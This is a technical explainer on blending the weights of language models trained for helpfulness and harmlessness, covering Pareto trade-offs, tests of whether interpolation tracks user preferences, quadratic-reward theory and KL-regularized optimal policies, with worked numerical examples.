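# When interpolating the weights of aligned language models tracks their trade-offs, and when it fails

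## What it means for interpolation to track a trade-off

Weight interpolation blends two neural networks by averaging the numbers that define them. Developers of language models use it to trade one trained quality against another. For example, they train one copy of a model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then average the two in whatever proportion a user prefers. They can change the proportion after training with almost no extra computation, but averaging does not guarantee that the resulting model will behave like a sensible compromise.

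### Weights, rewards and endpoints

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine those probabilities. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually with a narrower aim. The original model is the starting checkpoint (θ0), and the fine-tuned model is an endpoint. An endpoint's update, which many papers call a task vector, is its weights minus the starting checkpoint's weights.

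Most of the endpoints discussed here come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimize the language model by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model. The reward model is a second network that gives each response a single score, and it is trained to score the response people preferred above the one they rejected.

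The score is only a proxy for what people value, and a language model that maximizes it without restraint may end up exploiting the reward model's errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual remedy, a penalty inside the quantity that training maximizes:

average over prompts x and responses y of [ r(x, y) − β · KL(πθ ‖ πref) ]

Here r is the reward model's score, πθ is the language model in training, and πref is a fixed reference policy, usually the starting checkpoint. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The penalty applies to output probabilities rather than to the weights, which are what interpolation changes.

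Many experiments save memory with low-rank adapters (LoRA). LoRA freezes each weight matrix W0 and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while the two factors of a rank-8 correction have 65,536 in total. Each endpoint is then the frozen model plus a small file containing these factors.

Given two endpoints θ1 and θ2 from the same starting checkpoint, interpolation computes

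θ(λ) = (1−λ)θ1 + λθ2

for an interpolation coefficient λ between 0 and 1. If one weight is 0.58 in the first endpoint and 0.46 in the second, then at λ = 0.25 it is 0.55. The same formula in terms of updates reads θ0 + (1−λ)τ1 + λτ2, so the midpoint keeps half of each update. With adapters there is a wrinkle. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, merge adapters tensor by tensor, and if that means averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately, the result differs from averaging the full weights: it contains products of one model's B with the other model's A, which neither training run produced.

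### The trade-off and the yardstick

Suppose two reward models score helpfulness and harmlessness from 0 to 10. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 4 | 4 |
| A, trained for helpfulness alone | 9 | 3 |
| B, trained for harmlessness alone | 3 | 9 |
| C, trained on an equal mix of both | 7 | 7 |
| D | 6 | 5 |
| E | 4 | 8.2 |

Model C scores higher than D on both rewards, so there is no reason to pick D if only these two rewards matter. No model in the table beats A, B, C or E on both rewards, and switching between any two of these four raises one reward and lowers the other. These four form the Pareto front, the set of models for which no attainable model is better on one reward without being worse on another.

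A user's position on the front depends on a preference weight µ, which sets how much the second reward counts in the combined reward (1−µ)R1 + µR2. The direct way to serve that user is multi-objective retraining, which trains a model on the combined reward from the start. Model C is the result for µ = 0.5. Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Soups*, compared methods at 11 preference settings for two objectives and 21 for three, and their retraining baseline needed a separate model for every setting. For two objectives, interpolation needs only two training runs, however many settings users ask for, and the blended model takes no more compute to run than either endpoint.

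Researchers therefore usually judge interpolation against retraining, although retrained models may not achieve the best possible trade-off. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that the true Pareto front is unknown in real applications, because a better algorithm or better data could always move it. They define the front relative to a shared training procedure and compare blends with retrained models while holding everything else constant. A blend can outperform the retrained models in this comparison without being the best possible model.

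Weighted rewards can also miss models on the front, such as model E. No value of µ selects E, because it outscores B only when µ is below about 0.56 and outscores C only when µ is above about 0.71. Kong and colleagues note that, in general, a weighted sum cannot reach the parts of a front that bend inwards. According to *GDPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with several rewards, a model in training often concentrates on a much easier objective regardless of the assigned weights. If harmlessness is far easier to learn than helpfulness, a model retrained at µ = 0.5 may not be an even compromise either.

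### Four tests

"Interpolation tracks the trade-off" can mean at least four things, and papers do not always say which one they have checked.

1. The no-dip test: at every λ, each reward stays at or above the straight-line average of its two endpoint values.
2. The monotonicity test: as λ rises, each reward moves in one direction only, so that more weight on the harmless endpoint never makes the model less harmless.
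3. The best-trade-off test: the blends match the best attainable trade-offs, in practice those of retrained models.
4. The λ = µ test: a user who sets the interpolation coefficient equal to the preference weight gets the intended balance.

Four invented paths between models A and B show how the tests come apart. Each cell gives helpfulness, then harmlessness.

| Path | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
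|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 9 / 3 | 7.5 / 4.5 | 6 / 6 | 4.5 / 7.5 | 3 / 9 |
| Overshooting | 9 / 3 | 9.3 / 4.6 | 7 / 7 | 5 / 8.4 | 3 / 9 |
| Late | 9 / 3 | 8.9 / 3.5 | 8.6 / 4.8 | 7 / 7 | 3 / 9 |
| Collapsing | 9 / 3 | 5 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 5 | 3 / 9 |

The collapsing path fails everything. It is what one would see if the averaged weights produced broken text.

A smooth change in rewards along the interpolation path is not evidence that the intermediate models are good compromises. On the straight path, both rewards change monotonically, but the midpoint scores 6 on each, while retraining reaches 7 on each.

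The overshooting path matches model C at the midpoint and never dips, but helpfulness rises before it falls. A user who cares only about helpfulness and sets λ = 0 therefore gets a less helpful model than one who sets λ = 0.25. The overshoot is welcome, but it fails the monotonicity test and makes λ harder to interpret. It also occurs in real models. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports merged models that are more accurate than both of their parents, with the largest gain exceeding four percentage points. These models also recover part of the calibration (the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right) that alignment training had damaged.

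On the late path, both rewards are monotone and the blends include the 7 / 7 compromise, but only at λ = 0.75. Someone who weights the two goals equally and sets λ = 0.5 gets a model with a harmlessness of 4.8, well below the straight-line value of 6. So a path can include good trade-offs and still fail both the no-dip test and the λ = µ test.

### What the coefficient promises

The λ = µ test needs a more careful definition than the others because "the intended balance" can be read in more than one way. On the stricter reading, the blend at λ = µ should score as well on the user's combined reward as any other blend on the path. Even the straight path fails this test for every µ strictly between 0 and 1 except 0.5. With µ = 0.6, the blend at λ = 0.6 has a combined score of 6.12, while the pure harmless endpoint has 6.6. The straight path exchanges one goal for the other at a constant rate,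 so the highest weighted sum is always at an endpoint.

A looser definition of tracking requires only the right order. *Merge and Guide* (2025), a paper on steering generation between several objectives, scores controllability by whether the ranking of the rewards matches the ranking of the stated preferences. The straight path and the late path both score perfectly, even though the late path's midpoint is far from an even balance. A good score is therefore closer to evidence of monotonicity than to evidence that λ can stand in for µ.

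*Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) observes that earlier methods set λ = µ directly when used for this kind of control, and gives a two-parameter example of what can go wrong. One reward is −(x−1)² − (y−1)², which peaks at (1, 1). The other is −(x−3)² − 4(y+1)², which peaks at (3, −1) and is much steeper in the y direction. For µ = 0.5, the best point is (2, −0.6), but the λ = 0.5 blend of the two peaks is (2, 0).

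The λ = 0.5 blend has a combined reward of −3.5, compared with −2.6 at the best point. The best blend on the line, at λ = 5/7 (about 0.71), has roughly −2.86. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from choosing the wrong λ, and a better choice recovers it without retraining. No λ can recover the remaining 0.26, because the best point is not on the line. Both rewards are monotone along this path, so the first two tests would not have detected the shortfall.

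For real language models, Kong and colleagues estimated how much reward is lost by setting λ = µ by comparing it with an oracle, an idealized procedure that tries many coefficients and keeps the best. The oracle gained up to 13.1 percent in combined reward on a helpfulness and safety task, and up to 24.7 percent on summarization with three rewards. These figures overstate what a user loses by setting λ = µ, because the oracle picks a new λ for every prompt, which no fixed setting can do. The case where the user wants only helpfulness gives a sense of how much they overstate it. There, λ = µ selects the unblended helpful endpoint, and the oracle still gains 6.4 percent.

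Tsoi and Dönmez tested this more directly by training a model at the target weight and comparing the blend with it. They used a series of six models, which ran from harmlessness alone through four mixtures to helpfulness alone. They blended only neighbouring models, which ought to be easier than blending the two specialists at the ends. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the blend and the trained model included zero in five of ten comparisons. At the target nearest to pure helpfulness, the blend scored well below the trained model on the helpfulness reward. They tested only halfway blends, with one training run per model. They concluded that blending covers the range usefully but does not reliably reproduce a directly trained model.

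### The two rewarded soups hypotheses

*Rewarded soups* was the first paper to state two of these tests explicitly. Rame and colleagues proposed training one model per reward from a shared starting point and then interpolating their weights, and they named two "working hypotheses" that the method depends on.

Working Hypothesis 1 is the no-dip test. In the two-model case it says that for every λ and for each reward Rk,

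Rk((1−λ)θ1 + λθ2) ≥ (1−λ)Rk(θ1) + λRk(θ2).

They call this linear mode connectivity, a term that earlier work had used for a single measure such as accuracy, and extend it to several rewards. Working Hypothesis 2, the strongest form of the best-trade-off test, is that the set of all interpolated models is a Pareto coverage set, meaning it contains at least one model for every combination of rewards on the Pareto front.

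The test of Hypothesis 1 on language models is weaker than the hypothesis itself. It plots one reward against the other and checks whether the curve of blends lies above the straight line joining the endpoints. The late path above would pass, because every blend on it has a total score above 12, the total along that line. Yet its harmlessness is below the straight-line average at each of the three intermediate values of λ. The test misses this shortfall because its plot omits λ.

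Rame and colleagues prove in a short lemma that, if Hypothesis 2 holds, then for any µ there is some λ whose blend is optimal for that user. The lemma does not identify this λ, and the hypotheses assume neither monotonicity nor λ = µ. They advise either setting λ = µ or choosing λ by trying several values on held-out examples. The late path shows how different the two procedures' results could be.

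### Kinds of evidence

All four tests rely on the reward scores being accurate, and they may not be. When Tsoi and Dönmez regenerated responses with a control on repetition, both reward scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 for models trained on one of their datasets, even though the weights hadn't changed. Long, repetitive text had caused at least part of an apparent conflict between two goals. It could also cause a dip in the scores halfway along an interpolation path.

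Mathematical theory can establish exactly when a test must hold, for instance when rewards are quadratic functions of the weights, but only for models that meet its assumptions. Measuring how far fine-tuning moves a model's weights, and whether two updates push the same parameters in opposite directions, helps to judge whether the model meets those assumptions, but doesn't show how a blend will answer a prompt. Controlled experiments do show this, and only they can compare a blend with a model retrained for the same preference. They are mostly modest in scale. Even in 2026, Kong and colleagues and Tsoi and Dönmez used models from 2023 and 2024 with about seven billion weights. Studies of many merges and of released models cover far more combinations and sometimes much larger systems, but they usually have no retrained model for comparison, so they are better at finding collapses than at judging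 whether a smooth path was also a good one.

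## Theory of quadratic rewards

Any mathematical theory of interpolation needs an assumption about how a reward changes with the weights. Rame and colleagues assume that each reward is a quadratic function of the weights, which is simple enough to work out all four tests by hand. This assumption is accurate near a reward's peak and becomes less accurate farther away.

### Why a reward looks quadratic near its peak

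Suppose a reward R has its peak at the weights θ*, and a model sits a small displacement d away. If R is smooth, Taylor's theorem gives

R(θ* + d) = R(θ*) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd + terms of third order and higher

Here g is the gradient, the list of slopes in each parameter. At a peak every slope is zero, since otherwise a small step uphill would raise the reward. The g·d term therefore vanishes. Halving the distance to the peak divides the quadratic term by four and the third-order term by eight, so close to the peak the quadratic term dominates the higher-order terms.

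H is the Hessian, a table of the reward's second derivatives with one row and one column per parameter. It describes how sharply the reward curves in each direction. A diagonal entry gives the curvature when one parameter moves alone, and an off-diagonal entry gives how moving one parameter changes the slope in another. For a model with seven billion weights, the Hessian has about 49 quintillion entries, too many to write out. The theory is useful mainly because it shows which properties of the Hessian matter.

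We write curvature as a positive number η, so that moving a distance d from the peak lowers the reward by ηd². A larger η means a steeper peak.

### Equal curvature in every direction

Rame and colleagues' Lemma 1 guarantees that for every µ, some λ is optimal, but it assumes that the blends cover the Pareto front. A model that maximizes the user's weighted sum must be on the front, because a model that beat it on the rewards would also have a higher sum. If the blends cover the front, one of them has the same rewards. Lemmas 2 and 3 are more informative because they address when the blends cover the front and how much reward is lost when they don't.

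Lemma 2 takes the simplest case, in which each reward falls off equally fast in every direction from its own endpoint:

Ri(θ) = Ri(θi) − ηi ‖θ − θi‖²

Only the distance to each endpoint matters here. Take any model off the line between θ1 and θ2 and move it to the nearest point on the line. It is now closer to both endpoints (or at worst to the segment between them), so both rewards have gone up. The best models for every preference are therefore blends, and interpolation passes the best-trade-off test completely. Setting the gradient of the combined reward to zero gives the right coefficient:

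λ = µη2 / ((1−µ)η1 + µη2)

The best λ equals µ at intermediate preferences only if the two rewards have equal curvature. If the second reward has four times the curvature of the first, a user with µ = 0.5 should set λ = 0.8, because moving away from the second endpoint lowers the second reward more than moving the same distance from the first endpoint lowers the first.

One can find the best λ without measuring any curvature. Let Δ1 be the amount of the first reward that is lost by going all the way from θ1 to θ2, and Δ2 the amount of the second reward that is lost by going the other way. Along the path, a quadratic reward that peaks at θ1 has fallen by Δ1λ², and one that peaks at θ2 is Δ2(1−λ)² below its maximum. The best blend is then at

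λ = µΔ2 / ((1−µ)Δ1 + µΔ2)

a formula that Rame and colleagues derive on the way to Lemma 3. It needs only four numbers, the two rewards at the two endpoints. It also shows when the λ = µ test should hold: when the two gaps are equal. The invented models A and B from earlier have a gap of 6 on each reward, so λ = µ would be right for them if their rewards were quadratic. If the harmlessness model scored from 0 to 100 instead, its gap would be 60, and µ = 0.5 would call for λ = 0.91. An "equal" preference between two reward models means little until someone has fixed their scales. In Rame and colleagues' image-captioning experiment, λ = µ came close to optimal, which is what one would expect if the gaps were similar on the scale they used.

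The same formulas give an easy test at λ = 0.5, where each reward should have lost only a quarter of its gap, because 0.5² is 0.25. For A and B that means 7.5 on both rewards, well above the 6 on the straight path. Blending a smaller share of the other endpoint into a model should lower that model's own reward even less, with a 10 percent share losing 1 percent of the gap.

### Different curvature in different parameters

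Real rewards do not fall off equally in every direction. Some parameters may matter a great deal for harmlessness and hardly at all for helpfulness. Lemma 3 lets each reward have a separate curvature for each parameter, written η1ʲ and η2ʲ for parameter j. This amounts to assuming that the Hessians are diagonal. The best value of each parameter still lies between its values at the two endpoints, but each now has its own best coefficient:

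λʲ = µη2ʲ / ((1−µ)η1ʲ + µη2ʲ)

Interpolation has to use one λ for all parameters. The resulting loss in reward is a weighted sum of squared errors, Σ pⱼ(λ − λʲ)², where λʲ is the best value for parameter j and the weight pⱼ is larger when the curvature is higher or the endpoints differ more on that parameter. The best shared λ is the weighted average of the λʲ, and the remaining loss depends on their variance around it. Parameters on which the endpoints agree have zero weight, whatever their curvature.

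To turn this into a guarantee, Rame and colleagues use a standard inequality that limits the variance of numbers confined to a known range. The gap between the best possible model and the best blend is at most

µ²(1−µ)² (MΔ1 − Δ2)(MΔ2 − Δ1) / [ (µ(1−µ)(M−1)² + M) · ((1−µ)Δ1 + µΔ2) ]

Each parameter has two curvatures, one for each reward, and M is the largest ratio of the larger to the smaller across all parameters. If M = 1, the two rewards have identical curvature in every parameter, so every λʲ equals µ. The variance of the λʲ is then zero, so the loss is zero and λ = µ is the right setting.

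The loss comes from steepness ratios that vary between parameters, so a large M does not by itself imply a large loss. If the second reward is exactly four times as steep as the first in every parameter, then M = 4, but all the λʲ are the same. Δ2 is then 4Δ1, so the factor MΔ1 − Δ2 is zero, and so is the bound.

Rame and colleagues plot the bound for two rewards that each equal 1 at their own endpoint and 0 at the other. Setting µ = 0.5 in their formula gives the following values.

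| Largest curvature ratio M | Combined reward of the best blend | Highest combined reward any model could have |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| No limit | 0.75 | 1.00 |

As M grows, a better method could gain more over the blend, but the blend itself does not get worse. In the extreme case, half of the parameters matter only for the first reward and half only for the second. The ideal model copies each half from the relevant endpoint and loses nothing on either reward, while a blend that uses λ = 1/2 for every parameter loses a quarter of each gap. So under this theory, a large M leads the blend to miss better compromises, but a collapse must have another cause.

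M is probably large in real networks. *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (Moayedikia, 2026) cites work that found that trained networks have high curvature in a few directions and almost none in most others. If two rewards have high curvature in different directions, the ratios become very large and the bound guarantees very little beyond the 0.75 in the table.

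For two rewards, the lemma doesn't really need the assumption of diagonal Hessians. Rame and colleagues defend the assumption with an observation from 1988 that Hessians are diagonally dominant, especially late in training, which is thin support for a modern language model. But by a standard result in linear algebra, a suitable change of coordinates makes any two strictly concave quadratics diagonal at once. This change keeps straight lines straight and does not affect λ. M then becomes the largest ratio between the two curvatures along any one direction in weight space. With three or more rewards, such coordinates need not exist.

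Rame and colleagues also use Lemma 3 to explain some of their own disappointing results. Blending did better relative to retraining when the rewards were similar. In captioning, retraining outperformed blending when one of the two rewards was METEOR, because optimizing that metric made the other scores worse. In image generation, retraining did better when they added a detector of unsafe images to two aesthetic rewards. They suggest that more diverse rewards have more different Hessians, and so a larger M. This is plausible, but they did not measure the curvatures. They also suggest an alternative explanation, that opposed rewards may push the endpoints so far apart that interpolating between them no longer works.

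### The Bone Soup example, worked through

The two-parameter example from Xie and colleagues illustrates each part of the theory. The rewards are R1 = −(x−1)² − (y−1)² and R2 = −(x−3)² − 4(y+1)², with µ = 0.5. The paper gives the true optimum and the plain average. The other figures below are not in the paper, but follow from applying the formulas in Lemma 3 and its proof to these rewards.

In the x direction both rewards have curvature 1, so the best coefficient is 0.5, which gives x = 2. In the y direction the curvatures are 1 and 4, so the best coefficient is 0.8, which gives y = −0.6. No single λ is therefore best in both directions. The squared-error formula gives x a weight of 4 and y a weight of 10, so the weighted average of the two coefficients is 5/7. The four-number formula gives the same answer, because Δ1 is 8 and Δ2 is 20.

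| Model | (x, y) | R1 | R2 | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True optimum | (2, −0.6) | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.60 |
| Best blend, λ = 5/7 | (2.43, −0.43) | −4.08 | −1.63 | −2.86 |
| Plain average, λ = 0.5 | (2, 0) | −2.00 | −5.00 | −3.50 |

The plain average loses 0.90, of which about 0.64 comes from using the wrong coefficient. The second reward is steeper and has the larger gap, so λ = 0.5 weights the blend too heavily towards the first. The other 0.26 is lost because a single λ sets both parameters.

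With M = 4, the bound on this second loss is 0.62, more than twice the true value. It is loose because a ratio of 4 in either direction would allow best coefficients anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, while the real ones are 0.5 and 0.8. Halving every score on R2 and raising µ to 2/3 is a change of units that leaves the user's preferences unchanged. It makes the second reward half as steep as the first in x and twice as steep in y, so M falls to 2. Converted back to the original units, the bound is then 0.26, exactly the true loss. Anyone applying Lemma 3 should therefore rescale the rewards first, or the bound may overstate the loss from interpolation.

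The example also shows why extra training runs help. As µ goes from 0 to 1, the true optimum moves along a curve between the endpoints, and interpolation replaces this curve with a straight line. A model retrained at µ = 0.5 lies on the curve, and two short lines that meet there follow the curve more closely than one long line. In captioning, Rame and colleagues found that interpolating with a model retrained at µ = 0.5 improved the front, which they took as a limitation of Hypothesis 2. Xie and colleagues use the same geometry when they train their endpoints on mixtures of the rewards.

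### What rises and dips imply

The no-dip and monotonicity tests need much weaker assumptions than Lemma 3, and they apply even when the rewards are not quadratic. It is enough that each reward is concave, meaning that its graph never falls below the straight line between any two of its points, and that each endpoint maximizes its own reward.

Concavity alone implies the no-dip test, which is the definition of concavity applied to the line between the endpoints. Monotonicity also uses the fact that the first reward is at its maximum at θ1. If that reward fell and later rose again on the way to θ2, its graph would have a low point below the line joining higher points on either side, which concavity rules out. So the first reward can only fall or stay level from θ1 to θ2. By the same argument, the second reward can only rise or stay level.

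If a reward rises above both of its endpoint values along a measured path, the argument implies that the model trained on that reward was not at the reward's peak. Training may have stopped short of the peak, or it may have gone past it, for example if the model kept improving on the training prompts after its score on new prompts had begun to fall. The overshooting path described earlier, on which helpfulness rose from 9 to 9.3 before falling, would need an explanation of this kind. For the first reward to rise at the start of a concave path, the direction towards θ2 must also be uphill for it, so a rise also indicates that the second training run moved the weights in a way that helps the first reward.

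A dip below the straight line between a reward's endpoint values has a different cause, because a reward that is concave over the whole path cannot fall below that line, wherever its peak is. Neither more training towards the same peak nor a different µ would explain the dip. On the late path, harmlessness went 3, 3.5, 4.8, 7, 9. The score accelerates at first, so it cannot be a quadratic that peaks at the harmless endpoint.

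The measuring scale can also produce dips. Many safety scores are percentages, which flatten out near 0 and 100. Suppose an underlying score falls as 4 − 8λ², a concave quadratic, and a logistic curve converts it into a probability of passing a test. At λ = 0.9 that probability is about 0.08, below the 0.11 on the straight line between the endpoints, even though the underlying score stays above its own straight line. The probability still falls monotonically, because an increasing change of scale preserves the order of scores. A shallow dip in a pass rate is therefore weaker evidence of trouble than a reversal.

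### Does training reach the peak?

Rame and colleagues argue that if the rewards are concave, it is reasonable to assume each training run reaches its reward's peak. Their own results suggest that runs often don't. In captioning, both training rewards changed monotonically with λ, but BLEU1 (a score for word overlap) changed linearly. A quadratic is flat at its peak, so if BLEU1 were quadratic and peaked at an endpoint, it would level off there. In image generation, the model trained on the ava aesthetic reward scored lower on that reward than blends that gave the other model 10 or 20 percent of the weight.

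Moayedikia found the same thing more often with BERT, a small language model from 2018. He fine-tuned it on four language-understanding tasks and merged pairs of the resulting models, using four methods, two merge weights and three random seeds. In 73 of 240 evaluations, the merged model had a lower validation loss on a task than the model fine-tuned on that task alone. A loss is a reward with its sign reversed. He attributes this result to the fine-tuned models not having reached the minimum of the validation loss.

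In RLHF, the KL penalty deliberately stops training short of the reward's peak, at the point where a further gain in reward would no longer outweigh the penalty for diverging further from the reference policy. The reward is therefore still sloping upwards at the endpoint. Rame and colleagues used such a penalty in all their language-model runs. The slope adds a term to the reward lost by interpolating, and this term grows with λ rather than with λ². Depending on the term's sign, mixing in 10 percent of the other endpoint may lose much more than 1 percent of the gap, or may even increase the reward.

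Moayedikia measured this term in a logistic regression with 15 parameters, which is small enough for exact calculation. His penalty acted on the weights instead of the outputs, so it is only an analogy for KL. With a weak penalty, the slope contributed 0.025 to the loss from merging and the curvature contributed 0.180. With a penalty about 56 times stronger, the slope's contribution was 22 times as large as the curvature's. According to his analysis, when both updates are added at full strength, the slope term reduces the loss if the updates point in similar directions and increases it if they conflict.

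The lemmas still hold under a penalty if they are applied to the penalized reward, which is the reward minus the penalty. Each endpoint maximizes its own penalized reward, provided that training converged, and multi-objective retraining with the same penalty maximizes the weighted sum of these penalized rewards. A quadratic penalty adds the same curvature to both rewards, which brings the ratio of their curvatures closer to 1. For example, curvatures of 1 and 4 have a ratio of 4, but adding 5 to each gives 6 and 9, with a ratio of 1.5. A stronger shared penalty should therefore bring blends closer to retrained models. The monotonicity result then holds for the penalized rewards, but the raw reward scores that papers plot may still rise and fall.

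### Does the quadratic hold along the whole path?

Moayedikia's logistic regression experiment also shows how quickly the quadratic approximation loses accuracy. He trained on each task to the exact optimum, added increasing amounts of the other task's update, and compared the true increase in loss with the quadratic prediction.

| Share of the other update added | Median error of the quadratic prediction |
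|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.9% |
| 0.25 | 7.1% |
| 0.5 | 13.6% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 2 | 38% |

At first the error grows in proportion to the distance, as expected if the neglected third-order term causes it. Interpolation covers distances in the same range. If two updates are equally long and at right angles, the distance between their endpoints is 1.4 times the length of the full update in this table. An error of 20 or 30 percent in the predicted loss would not change the broad shape of a path, but it is as large as many of the differences between blends and retrained models that the theory might be used to predict. The errors also vary widely around the median. With the full update added, one case in ten was off by more than 62 percent.

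Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct check for large networks in *MAP*. To find good trade-offs without evaluating thousands of merges, they evaluated between 30 and 250, depending on the number of tasks, and fitted a quadratic function of the merging coefficients to each task's score. On image classifiers built from CLIP, the R² of the fit (the share of variation it explains) was 0.953 for two tasks, 0.984 for four and 0.868 for eight. The updates were small, 1 to 2 percent of the size of the original weights.

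This is good evidence that scores vary smoothly with the coefficients, but weaker evidence for the lemmas. Li and colleagues let the fitted quadratic peak anywhere and curve in either direction, while the lemmas require a concave reward that peaks at its own endpoint. For bounded scores such as accuracy, their method can also apply an S-shaped function to the quadratic, which by itself can create dips. They merged classifiers trained on separate tasks, and those tasks may compete less than helpfulness and harmlessness do.

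Other evidence concerns only concavity. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), which interpolates between models that generate driving scenarios, reports rewards strictly above the straight line between the endpoints. Its endpoints were trained on combined rewards, which should make them easier to interpolate than models trained on a single reward each.

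Nobody has shown that curvature measurements can predict which language models will merge well, so M has so far been useful only for explaining results after the fact. Moayedikia tested such a prediction in his BERT experiment, using an estimate of curvature that the training algorithm already keeps. The curvature-weighted distance between a merged model and the model fine-tuned for a single task had a rank correlation of 0.30 with how much merging hurt performance on that task. Unweighted distance had a correlation of 0.39 and did better in every seed. He could not tell whether the quadratic theory had failed or the estimate was too crude, since it ignores every off-diagonal entry of the Hessian.

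### Preferences that are not weighted sums

All three lemmas describe a user who wants to maximize (1−µ)R1 + µR2. Many real preferences have another form. For example, a company might want the most helpful model whose harmlessness score is at least 7, and no µ expresses that directly. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only the linear case.

If the rewards are concave, this limitation matters less than it appears to. Every model on the Pareto front maximizes some weighted sum, so the company's ideal model is also the ideal model for some µ, even if the company never chooses a µ. Model E from the earlier table, which no µ could select, could not be on the front, because a blend of one quarter model C and three quarters model B would score at least 4 on helpfulness and 8.5 on harmlessness, compared with E's 4 and 8.2. The company would still have to find its λ by testing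 blends against its threshold, since it has no µ to copy.

Users may also care about something that neither reward measures. Rame and colleagues tested this in captioning by scoring blends of a BLEU1 model and a ROUGE model on metrics that neither run had optimized. The curves were concave, with blends that improved on both endpoints, and the best λ depended on which training reward the new metric resembled. For BLEU2, which is closely related to BLEU1, the best λ was near the BLEU1 endpoint. We should expect this from the argument about rises, because neither endpoint was trained to the peak of the new metric, so the peak along the path can fall anywhere between them.

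## Theory of KL-regularized policies

The quadratic theory is based on a model's weights and requires an assumption about how each reward depends on them. A second theory is based on the output probabilities, on which the KL penalty acts. It gives an exact formula for the best policy for every preference, whatever the shape of the rewards, and this policy can be computed from the endpoints' output probabilities alone. It is harder to determine whether averaging the endpoints' weights gives the same policy as combining their output probabilities.

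### The optimal policy for one reward

Fix a prompt and treat each possible response y as a single item with reward R(y). The penalized reward that RLHF maximizes is then

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / πref(y) ]

where the sums run over all responses. Now define a candidate policy

π*(y) = πref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β log[ π*(y) / πref(y) ] + β log Z. Substituting this into J cancels πref and leaves

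J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. π* multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(R/β), so the ratio of one response's probability to another's grows by a factor of about 2.7 for every β by which its reward is higher. By the same identity, the penalized reward of any other policy falls short of the optimum by β times its KL divergence from π*, a result that *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) also proves.

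No reward can raise the probability of a response if the reference model gives it zero probability. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this a condition of its theorem, and adds that language models usually give every token some probability, although the probability of a whole response may be extremely small. Computing π* exactly would require enumerating all responses, so training algorithms such as PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, only approximate it.

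### The optimal policy for two rewards

Suppose two endpoints have the same reference policy and the same β, and that each has reached the optimum for its own reward. The optimal policy for the combined reward (1−µ)R1 + µR2 is then

π(y) ∝ πref(y) exp( [(1−µ)R1(y) + µR2(y)] / β ) ∝ π1(y)^(1−µ) · π2(y)^µ

where ∝ means "equal up to the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1". The second step works because πref is the product of πref^(1−µ) and πref^µ, so each endpoint can take its share. This is a normalized geometric mixture of the endpoints. Neither reward appears in it, so anyone who has the two endpoints can compute it without the reward models. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, build their method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), on this result.

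A language model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token, then converts the logits to probabilities with softmax, which exponentiates and normalizes them. Multiplying powers of probabilities is the same as averaging their logarithms, so a geometric mixture of two models is a weighted average of their logits, called logit mixing.

For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers: A is helpful but harmful, B is harmless but unhelpful, and C is a reasonable compromise. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and β is 0.5. The rewards for A, B and C, in that order, are R1 = (2, 0, 1.2) and R2 = (0, 2, 1.2).

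| Answer | Helpful endpoint | Harmless endpoint | Optimal even mixture | Average of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82.0% | 1.5% | 28.6% | 41.7% |
| B | 1.5% | 82.0% | 28.6% | 41.7% |
| C | 16.5% | 16.5% | 42.7% | 16.5% |

At µ = 0.5 the combined rewards for A, B and C are 1, 1 and 1.2, so C is the best answer, and the optimal policy produces it about 43 percent of the time. Averaging the probabilities produces C only about 17 percent of the time, because it amounts to picking one endpoint at random for each response, and neither endpoint produces C often. The geometric mixture gives more weight to answers that have a reasonable probability under both endpoints. For example, the geometric mean of C's two probabilities is 16.5 percent, compared with about 11 percent for A.

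*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu et al., 2026) describes the same contrast in terms of KL divergence. The geometric mixture is the policy π that minimizes the weighted average of KL(π ‖ πi) over the endpoints πi, which penalizes responses that are likely under π but unlikely under an endpoint. Averaging the probabilities minimizes the weighted average of KL(πi ‖ π), which penalizes responses that are likely under an endpoint but unlikely under π.

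Under this theory, logit mixing passes the best-trade-off test and the λ = µ test exactly, as long as the rewards include the KL penalty. Both penalized rewards are also monotone. Using raw instead of penalized rewards changes the result of the quadratic theory's check, that each reward should have lost a quarter of its gap at the midpoint. In the example above, the optimal even mixture has lost 47 percent of the gap in raw helpfulness and 29 percent in penalized helpfulness.

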